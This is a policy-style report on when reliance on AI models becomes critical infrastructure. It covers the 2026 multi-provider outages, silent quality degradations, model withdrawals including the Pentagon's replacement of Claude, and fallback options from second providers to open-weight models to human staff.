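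Some reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth failure. Downdetector collected about 500 complaints about Gemini, while complaints about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States. CircleID found no incident for that day in Google's service history. However, *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) cites outside monitoring that detected a short period of failures in Gemini's API, the interface other programs use to access the model. Gemini therefore probably had a brief and fairly minor problem.

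### Did the outages share a cause?

Later evidence is against early reports that a fault in Microsoft's Azure cloud caused the outages. Schoon noted that complaints about Azure were rising and that all three companies used it, and Mathrubhumi later reported that a suspected Azure fault appeared to be "at the heart" of the outages. But Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) lists no September incidents except those on the 29th and 30th. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon and Google had reported no cloud downtime either, and the network company Cloudflare said it was running normally. The rise in Azure complaints is weak evidence of an Azure fault, because people who can't reach ChatGPT may report a fault at Microsoft if they know the companies are linked.

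A link between the Claude and Grok outages is more plausible, because the two services failed within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company didn't name them. But Anthropic, which rents capacity at Colossus, SpaceX's data centres in the Memphis area, attributed its outage to an "infrastructure issue" without saying whose infrastructure was at fault.

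Some evidence also points against a link. Claude Sonnet 5 had already gone down for 19 minutes almost an hour before Grok failed. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX rented out the Colossus 1 site after having trouble connecting it to its other data centres. The two models may therefore run mostly in different buildings, though the buildings could still share a power supply or a network.

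ChatGPT's failure seems less connected to the others. It began over an hour later, and an OpenAI spokesperson blamed the routing error, although the company's status notice gave no cause. ITPro reports a theory among users that people locked out of Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make the failure part of a cascade. Both explanations could be true, since a surge in traffic could have exposed a routing fault, but only OpenAI has the traffic data to check.

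Coincidence is also possible. Suppose ChatGPT has a fault of this size once a month, at random, and Claude and Grok together have 20 outages a year, each lasting three and a half hours. A ChatGPT fault would then begin during one of those outages about once in ten years. If faults are more common in busy working hours, as seems likely, the overlap would happen more often. No company has confirmed a common cause.

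### Outages that start outside the model

Microsoft's explanation of another outage that month is much more detailed. On 29 September, its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, failed intermittently in the Sweden Central region from 10:03 to 15:58 UTC. The fault was in a system that looks up customers' account settings, which the service needs before it can pass a request to a model:

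1. Microsoft updated an internal program that kept copies of these settings. The update cleared the copies at a busy time of day.
2. The program then had to request the settings again from the main system. Two other defects made this worse, and traffic to that system rose to about 20 times its normal level.
3. The system's servers ran out of network connections and could no longer reach their database.
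4. An automatic health check treated those servers as broken and restarted them. This left fewer servers to handle the load, so more of them failed the check.

The database was healthy, and adding more servers and memory didn't help. Service recovered 18 minutes after engineers changed the health check so it no longer needed a database connection. AWS's load balancers had a similar problem in October 2025, when they kept removing healthy servers.

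An outage can also produce a misleading error code. According to OpenAI (2026), its systems wrongly rejected Codex requests during a disruption of more than two hours on 2 June 2026, returning the code that normally means a customer has sent too many requests. A program that receives this code will often wait and try again, so it may be slow to switch to its fallback.

### What Ookla's complaint data can show

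Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes how Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, measured how often AI services are disrupted. Ookla calculated each service's median number of US complaints per day over 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service's complaints for the day exceeded ten times its median.

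ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day on which two services exceeded their thresholds counts twice. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and for most of the increase over the year. The other three services had 12 between them, twice the total for all four a year earlier.

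Claude's total partly reflects its growth. Claude received almost no complaints until mid-July 2025, a period that makes up about 41% of the study. Its median day was therefore probably one of the quietest since July, and ten times the median is a low threshold for a service that was growing quickly. If a service had a median of 20 complaints a day and its users then increased twelvefold with no change in reliability, an ordinary day would bring 240 complaints and count as a disruption.

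The method has the opposite effect on a service that was already popular. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, but it had four of the five days with the most complaints in the study, including 2 December 2025, with about 68,000.

Downdetector's counts also rely on complaints from people, so they don't include faults that only software encounters, such as a failed API call from a bank's system to a model. The counts don't identify causes either. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) attributes the disruptions to rapid growth, cloud failures and complex tasks for AI agents, but a user whose request fails usually can't tell which of these is responsible.

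Providers' own availability figures are a better measure of lost time. Anthropic reported that the Claude API was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). This amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption, a level the institute considers substandard for business services. The harm depends on how those hours are distributed. An ambulance service that can manage for four hours without its dispatch model could get through twenty one-hour outages, but not one that lasted twenty hours.

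Little independent research is available to compare with the companies' figures. Chu, Talluri and colleagues compiled data on eight services from three providers for *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* and found few earlier studies.

### Claude's silent degradation in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

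- A routing error involved the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the text as the model produced it. This affected two Opus models from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, disrupted the step that picks out the likeliest next words. It affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

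The last two faults lasted between four days and almost two weeks. At first, the complaints seemed to reflect normal variation in performance. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Two customers who used the same model at the same moment could get answers of different quality.

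An uptime monitor typically sends a request and checks that a valid reply comes back in time. Claude was still replying, so such a monitor would have recorded a healthy service. Someone had to judge the content of the answers to detect these faults.

Even a customer who regularly tested the model could have missed these faults. Suppose a bank tests a model regularly, and the model normally gets 5% of the questions wrong. A fault then affects 16% of requests and spoils one in ten of those answers, which raises the error rate to about 6.5%. On 200 questions, the bank would expect 13 errors instead of 10, a difference that often occurs by chance. On 5,000 questions, it would expect about 325 instead of 250, which is unlikely to be chance. The bank would therefore need to run frequent tests with thousands of questions whose answers it knows.

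### Updates that make a service worse

Deliberate changes can also lower quality. Anthropic made three in March and April 2026 that affected its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains what went wrong:

- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning that the agent did, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
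- On 26 March it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the agent lost its earlier reasoning again at every later step, so it kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

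Anthropic had explained the first change to users inside the program, but it hadn't expected the harm from the other two. The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The length instruction passed weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop in performance showed up only later, on one test in a broader set.

These changes didn't affect the API, so organisations that used the models directly, with their own instructions, avoided all three. But a provider can also replace the model itself without telling its customers, and even a better model can break a service built around the old one. Suppose a hospital's software sorts patients' messages by looking for the word "urgent" in the model's reply. If an updated model writes "needs attention today" instead, the software will file those messages as routine, and some patients will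 wait longer for help.

Providers can reduce this risk by letting customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which works until the provider retires it.

### Withdrawal

Retirement is the most ordinary kind of withdrawal, and providers often announce it months ahead. Users of a consumer app may get less warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Developers could still use the model through the API.

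A provider's insolvency could end access to all its models at once, because they are so expensive to run. According to a SpaceX stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, or about $41 million a day. Anthropic is not known to have missed a payment. But if a provider with bills of that size became insolvent, its administrators might be unable to keep the models running while they looked for a buyer.

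According to the same filing, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has other suppliers, so losing this one might only make Claude slower or force the company to ration access. But a hospital that uses Claude is not a party to the agreement and might not hear about the notice until its service got worse.

Regulators can act faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI promptly blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access about four weeks later, after making changes to address the regulator's privacy concerns. A court could similarly order a provider to stop offering a model during a lawsuit.

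Sanctions can cause a customer to lose service even if it has paid its bills and kept to its contract. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. The dispute concerned email and office software, but an AI provider could face the same choice. A government can also decide that its own agencies should stop using a provider, as in the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

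### How the three kinds of failure compare

| Failure | Warning | Visibility | Who is hit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Usually none | High, though the error message may mislead | Customers in one region, all of a provider's customers, or those of several providers |
| Silent degradation | Usually none | Low, often for days or weeks | Some or all users of one model or product |
| Withdrawal | From almost none to several months | High once access ends | One customer, one country, or everyone who uses the model |

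The ambulance services in the earlier example could manage for four hours without their dispatch model but would need three months to replace it. They could have got through any of the outages of 3 September, though Grok's ended only 23 minutes before their limit. The Azure outage on 29 September lasted almost six hours, which would have been too long.

If the provider retired the model with three months' notice, the services would have just enough time to install another, provided they started immediately. An order like the Italian one would leave them without a replacement for most of those three months. If the model degraded silently, it would still choose ambulances, but less well, and the dispatchers would have no obvious reason to switch to their paper maps. This could continue for weeks without the four-hour limit applying.

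## What can take over when a model is lost

An organisation that loses a model can send the work to another AI provider, run a model on its own machines, or give the work back to people. How well any of these works depends on what the organisation prepared beforehand and on how many others need the same substitute at the same time.

### Switching to a second provider

Many organisations reach AI models through a gateway, a program that sits between their own software and the providers. When the first provider returns errors or takes too long, the gateway sends the request to the second. This takes seconds if the organisation already has accounts with both. (Both routes then run through the gateway, so a fault there cuts off both.)

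Getting usable answers from the second model is harder. Developers write prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what to do, and may spend months adjusting them to suit one model. They also give the model tools, functions such as "list the free ambulances" that it calls by writing a request in a fixed format. A different model may interpret the same prompt differently, call the wrong tool or leave out part of the request.

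An ambulance service's software might expect the model to return only a vehicle number. If the second model chose the right ambulance but added a sentence explaining why, the software couldn't read the answer. The service could discover this beforehand by running 2,000 past calls through the second model. If 1% of the answers were unreadable, a service handling 600 calls a day would have six failures daily. Developers might need an afternoon to fix the prompt, which is too long during an outage. They also need to repeat the test whenever either provider changes its model.

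One way to keep the second route working is to send it a small share of the real work all year, perhaps 2%. An expired password or an unsigned data agreement then shows up early, when it affects only a few requests.

Running some cases through both models would also help detect silent degradation. If the two normally disagree on 4% of cases and that rises to 9%, one of them has probably changed. The comparison misses errors that the models share, though, and these are common. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

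### How much a second provider helps

Suppose that two providers are each down for 0.5% of hours, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down in a given hour is 0.5% of 0.5%, which comes to about 0.2 hours (13 minutes) a year. But some failures may hit both at once, because the providers share a cloud, a network or a piece of software. Let *p* be the share of hours each provider is down, and let *β* be the proportion of that downtime that comes from shared failures. The share of hours when both are down is then roughly:

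*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that every provider has a separate failure in the same hour. Nuclear safety engineers have used this "beta factor" model since the 1970s for equipment such as backup pumps. With *β* at 10%, shared failures contribute 4.4 hours a year, and separate failures that coincide contribute less than 0.2 hours.

| Arrangement | Hours a year with no provider |
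|---|---|
| One provider | 43.8 |
| Two providers, no shared failures | 0.2 |
| Two providers, 10% of failures shared | 4.6 |
| Two providers, 5% of failures shared | 2.4 |
| Three providers, 10% of failures shared by all three | 4.4 |

The second provider is still well worth having, since it removes about nine-tenths of the downtime. But an organisation that assumed the two providers fail independently would get about 20 times the downtime it expected. Adding a third provider with the same shared weakness would cut downtime by only about eleven minutes a year, while halving the shared failures would cut it by more than two hours. An organisation with two providers should therefore probably check which clouds and regions those providers run on before it pays for a third.

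Nobody seems to have measured *β* for AI providers, so 10% is only an illustration. The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 lasted 93 minutes, far more overlap than independent failures would produce in a typical year. But one incident with several possible explanations is not enough to estimate *β*.

The formula also gives only an average. An average of 4.6 hours a year could mean several short interruptions every year or a single 23-hour interruption every five years, far longer than the four hours the ambulance services in the earlier example could withstand.

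### When everyone switches at once

To take over, a second provider needs enough spare capacity when the first provider's customers arrive. For example, two providers might each receive 100 requests a second and be able to handle 120. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other receives 200 requests a second and has to turn away 40% of them. Programs that retry after each refusal add more requests. The second provider's existing customers now get errors too.

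The formula accounts for failures with a common cause but not for one failure causing another, so a surge would raise the hours with no provider above 4.6.

A user organisation can protect itself by paying for reserved capacity at the second provider all year. This works for one ambulance service or for fifty, but it would be expensive if everyone did it. If all of the first provider's customers reserved their full needs this way, the second provider would have to keep enough capacity idle to handle 100 requests a second, which is as much as it normally uses.

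### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The best-documented case of replacing a model in important work is the US Department of Defense's break with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that no other AI system could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud until shortly before the break.

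The dispute was over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

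On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase out existing systems. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from any commercial activity with it, as the law firm Taft describes in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. He also gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

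The American strikes on Iran began that weekend, and the military used Claude in them, two sources told CBS News.

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Davies's memo allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Exemptions were limited to mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative", and a unit requesting one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. These conditions were close to a test of dependence, but they came only after the decision to remove the model.

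Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products being used in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

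Some contractors acted sooner. Within days of the order, an investor in defence start-ups said that ten of the companies his firm had backed had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence, had switched "months ago", and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month. The 180-day limit had run out on 2 September, so about a tenth of the work overran it, and it is unclear whether exemptions covered that work. In early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono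 deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, so the whole replacement took about seven months.

ChatGPT and Grok took over much of the work. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. The department also added both models to GenAI.mil, its portal for everyday work, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

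Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That may be true, but Palantir supplies Maven, and Michael was defending his own department's decision. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the lack of AI agents and API access on GenAI.mil, so the comparison doesn't measure what the Pentagon lost by giving up Claude.

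The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She permanently blocked the measures before her court but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI (2026), *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Michael said in early September that this designation still stood (FedScoop (2026), *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one (Reuters (2026), *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

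In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse's reason was that the court had overturned similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

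The case is good evidence of how long replacement can take, but weak evidence of what a sudden loss would do, because Claude kept running until the substitutes were ready. If Claude had stopped on 27 February, the military would have begun the strikes on Iran without it and waited at least several weeks for another model.

Seven months is also a poor estimate for other users. A hospital wouldn't need to get its new model approved for classified networks, which probably saves months. But the Pentagon has a vast budget and three large AI companies wanted its business, while a small ambulance service might wait weeks for a supplier to reply.

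### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model protects against withdrawal in a way that a second provider can't. Once an organisation has downloaded the model, the developer can't switch off or change that copy, and it still works if the developer goes bankrupt. If the organisation also owns the machines that run the model, it keeps working when the internet connection or the cloud fails.

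The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

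Other measures, mostly from before Kimi K3.1 Pro, suggest a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would handle a hospital's messages, because the model won't have seen those before either.

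Whether a backup model can do the job matters more than how far it is behind the best model. A dispatch service that was satisfied with the best closed model of early September might be satisfied with Kimi K3.1 Pro today, once it had retested its prompts. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* judges that open models can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed ones. A stored copy does fall further behind over time, because it stays the same while newer models are released. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that.

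Hardware is the larger obstacle. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model uses only some of them for each word, which reduces calculation, but the machine still needs fast access to all of them. If each parameter takes one byte, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. Compressing each to half a byte reduces this to 1.4 terabytes but lowers quality somewhat.

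Nvidia's DGX B300, a server with eight AI chips, has about 2.3 terabytes of chip memory. One server could hold the compressed model with some memory left to run it, and the larger version would need two. Each server costs several hundred thousand dollars and draws around 14 kilowatts, which a hospital's emergency power supply would have to cover. The hospital would need a second server in case the first broke, and staff who could run both. 송 also describes the model as slow and its answers as long, which matters if an ambulance crew is waiting for them.

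Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, needs about 0.55 terabytes when compressed in the same way. Narrow tasks may need far less. A model with 30 billion parameters would fit into about 15 gigabytes, which a single good graphics card can hold, and might be able to sort patients' messages by urgency. An organisation that needs only one part of a large model's work during an outage could save a lot of money by testing to find the smallest model that can do it.

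Renting a machine to run the open-weight model is cheaper than owning one, but it makes the customer dependent on a cloud provider again. The customer can still move the same model to another cloud without rewriting prompts, which is an advantage over switching between closed models.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an American operator might have to stop using them. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report on American companies' use of such models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

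Replacing a banned open-weight model could take years, longer than the Pentagon took to replace Claude. The Pentagon knew where its main AI contracts were, but a water company might not know that its maintenance software contained an open-weight model, because anyone can copy such a model, adapt it and build it into a product under another name. Unlike other kinds of withdrawal, a ban would end only the permission to use the model, which would still run. A government could therefore let a hospital keep a banned model for emergencies, much as the Pentagon memo allowed exemptions for Claude.

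If the proposal became law, American infrastructure operators would probably have to choose a backup like Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. That gap would matter little for most fallback work. The greater danger is that an operator will have built its service around a Chinese model and have no substitute ready when the ban takes effect.

### What happened when people lost access

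People are the substitute that needs no provider and no chips. The evidence on how they cope mostly comes from short losses.

Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 let economists compare people who had lost access with people who hadn't. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professionals in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose in Italy, so some of the recovery may have come from people who had regained access to ChatGPT.

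*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later analysis by the same economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of code as well as the amount. After the block, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% fall therefore depends on the programmers and the measure chosen, and is not a reliable estimate of how much losing a model reduces productivity.

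ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time. Few employers, if any, had cut staff or scrapped an old procedure because of it, so the programmers went back to working as they had the previous autumn.

Outages offer many more cases, though each is shorter. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that fewer shares were traded while ChatGPT was down. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, presumably because investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it. This is good evidence that investors relied on the model, but it doesn't show that the market depended on it. Trading continued, and investors who wanted help with an earnings report could wait until the service came back.

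More recent work suggests that people have become less willing to do without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has been running an experiment that randomly assigns whether developers may use AI for each task. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Most of them could presumably still do the work, but a fallback that relies on people who dislike working without AI may start slowly. Experiments of this kind also leave out the tasks for which people rely on AI most, because developers withhold them.

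*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian, Dumbalska and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people in all. Some worked with an AI assistant on problems such as mathematics, then had to finish the task without it. After only about ten minutes of assistance, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had help. Ten minutes is too short to forget mathematics, so this probably reflects motivation, or the practice they had missed on the earlier problems, rather than lost skill. The effect may still matter at a dispatch desk, where the first minutes after an outage could be the worst.

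### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from a study of four Polish clinics, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, but used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

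Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of training doesn't explain the fall.

Something other than the AI might explain why the doctors' detection rate fell. The study was observational, so the patients seen before and after the AI was introduced may have differed. The clinics also did many more examinations in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either their skill had fallen so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients or the workload had changed for everyone. Even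 if lost skill explains only half of the fall, that would still be a serious effect after three months.

Workers may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned to use a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz taken soon afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill engineers need most when something breaks and the model is unavailable. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

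Participants who let the assistant write all the code generally scored poorly, while those who asked it to explain ideas did much better. But participants chose how to use it, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The trial was also small and tested a single short task, and it can't show whether the assisted engineers would have caught up within a month.

Aviation has a longer record of automation, and its effect on pilots depends on the type of skill. Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually switched off the automation. The pilots were rusty at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, but these skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display,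 working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. If relying on AI has a similar effect, a dispatcher who loses it might still remember how to use the radio and the paper map, but be slow to judge which waiting call to answer first.

### Whether people would adapt

One reply to these worries is that people adapt quickly. Italian programmers seem to have recovered within days, and hospitals have coped with losing far more than an AI model. In May 2021 a ransomware attack cut off the Irish public health service from its patient records and laboratory systems. Staff went back to pen and paper and kept emergency care running, though hospitals cancelled many appointments. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (PwC, 2021) reports that recovery took until late September, by which time the service had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

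This is some of the best evidence that people can replace computers for months. But the Irish hospitals, which had lost their records and messages, still had the doctors and nurses who made the decisions every day. The Italian programmers also still had their jobs and recent practice. A model that takes over decisions can remove the need to employ the people who used to make them.

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 letters a day. Forty people used to read them, 250 each, but a model now does the reading and 12 of those people remain. If the model fails for an hour, the letters wait and nobody outside the office notices. If it fails for two weeks, 100,000 letters arrive over ten working days and the staff can read 30,000 of them, or 24,000 if lack of practice has slowed them by a fifth. The office could hire 28 more people, but finding and training them might take two months.

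Records of past outages would make this office look resilient, because it had recovered from every short one, and so would an afternoon's fallback drill. The office's capacity fell by 70% without affecting its performance in short outages, because these mainly test whether work can wait. A long outage tests how much work people can do. We can therefore learn little from Italy or from ChatGPT's outages about what happens when an organisation loses a model for a month after using it for five years.

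Long losses do allow time for other substitutes to arrive. If engineers can bring in a second provider within ten days, the office's 12 staff only have to deal with the letters that can't wait until then, such as those from families with no money for food. If fewer than 3,000 letters a day are urgent, 12 people may be enough. But they would need some way to find the urgent letters among the 10,000, and in an office like this one the model probably did the sorting too.

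## A test for when dependence becomes critical

None of the laws described earlier compares the time needed to replace a lost AI model with the time a service can wait for it. A test for critical dependence needs that comparison as well as the most useful parts of the existing legal tests. Combining them gives four conditions, and dependence on a model is critical when all four hold:

1. Without the model, an essential service falls below a safe minimum.
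2. No substitute can take over within the service's tolerable outage.
3. Many of the organisations that provide the service lose the model together.
4. The combined harm is national in scale.

| Condition | Closest criteria in existing law |
|---|---|
| Service below a safe minimum | "Debilitating impact" in the US definition; "significant disruptive effect" in the EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive |
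| No substitute in time | DORA's criteria on alternatives and switching time; UK impact tolerances |
| Many lose it together | DORA's shares of client firms and assets; number and type of client firms in the UK regime for critical third parties |
| National harm | US and UK definitions of critical infrastructure; the directive's criteria on users and area |

The safe minimum is usually well below normal service. For card payments, it might mean people can still buy food, medicine and fuel, even if other purchases have to wait. Managers or regulators should set the minimum in advance, because during a failure they may be tempted to define it as whatever they can still deliver.

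How many organisations count as "many" depends on how much work the others can take on. In the earlier hospital example, the harm jumped when a sixth hospital failed. Hacker and colleagues include this kind of harm, which is greater than the sum of the individual harms, among their criteria for systemic risk. They also warn that the EU AI Act's computing power threshold may overlook smaller AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure. The four conditions can cover those systems because they don't depend on a model's size.

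The test leaves out some serious local failures. The loss of an island's only emergency department might meet neither the third nor the fourth condition. The hospital would need a fallback just as much, but its failure alone would not make the model critical national infrastructure.

Shelby sorts a firm's AI components into four tiers. The highest tier is for components that are highly critical and have no workable fallback. That roughly covers the first two conditions for one firm. The third condition requires information from the whole sector, as Shelby acknowledges, because a firm can't see which models its competitors rely on.

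### Why a small share of spending proves little

An AI model could meet all four conditions and still cost very little. If 60 ambulance services each paid £50,000 a year for a dispatch model, the total would be £3 million, which is too small to notice in national accounts.

According to a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a small change in one industry's productivity affects national output in an efficient economy in proportion to that industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales worth 1% of GDP becomes 10% less productive, national output falls by about 0.1%. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring small inputs, but it does not extend to large losses. Estimating the effect of those also requires knowing who uses the industry's products and what they use them for.

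*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) tests this idea by comparing Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem predicts equal damage from equal shocks. But Walmart's customers can go to another shop, while most factories can't run without electricity.

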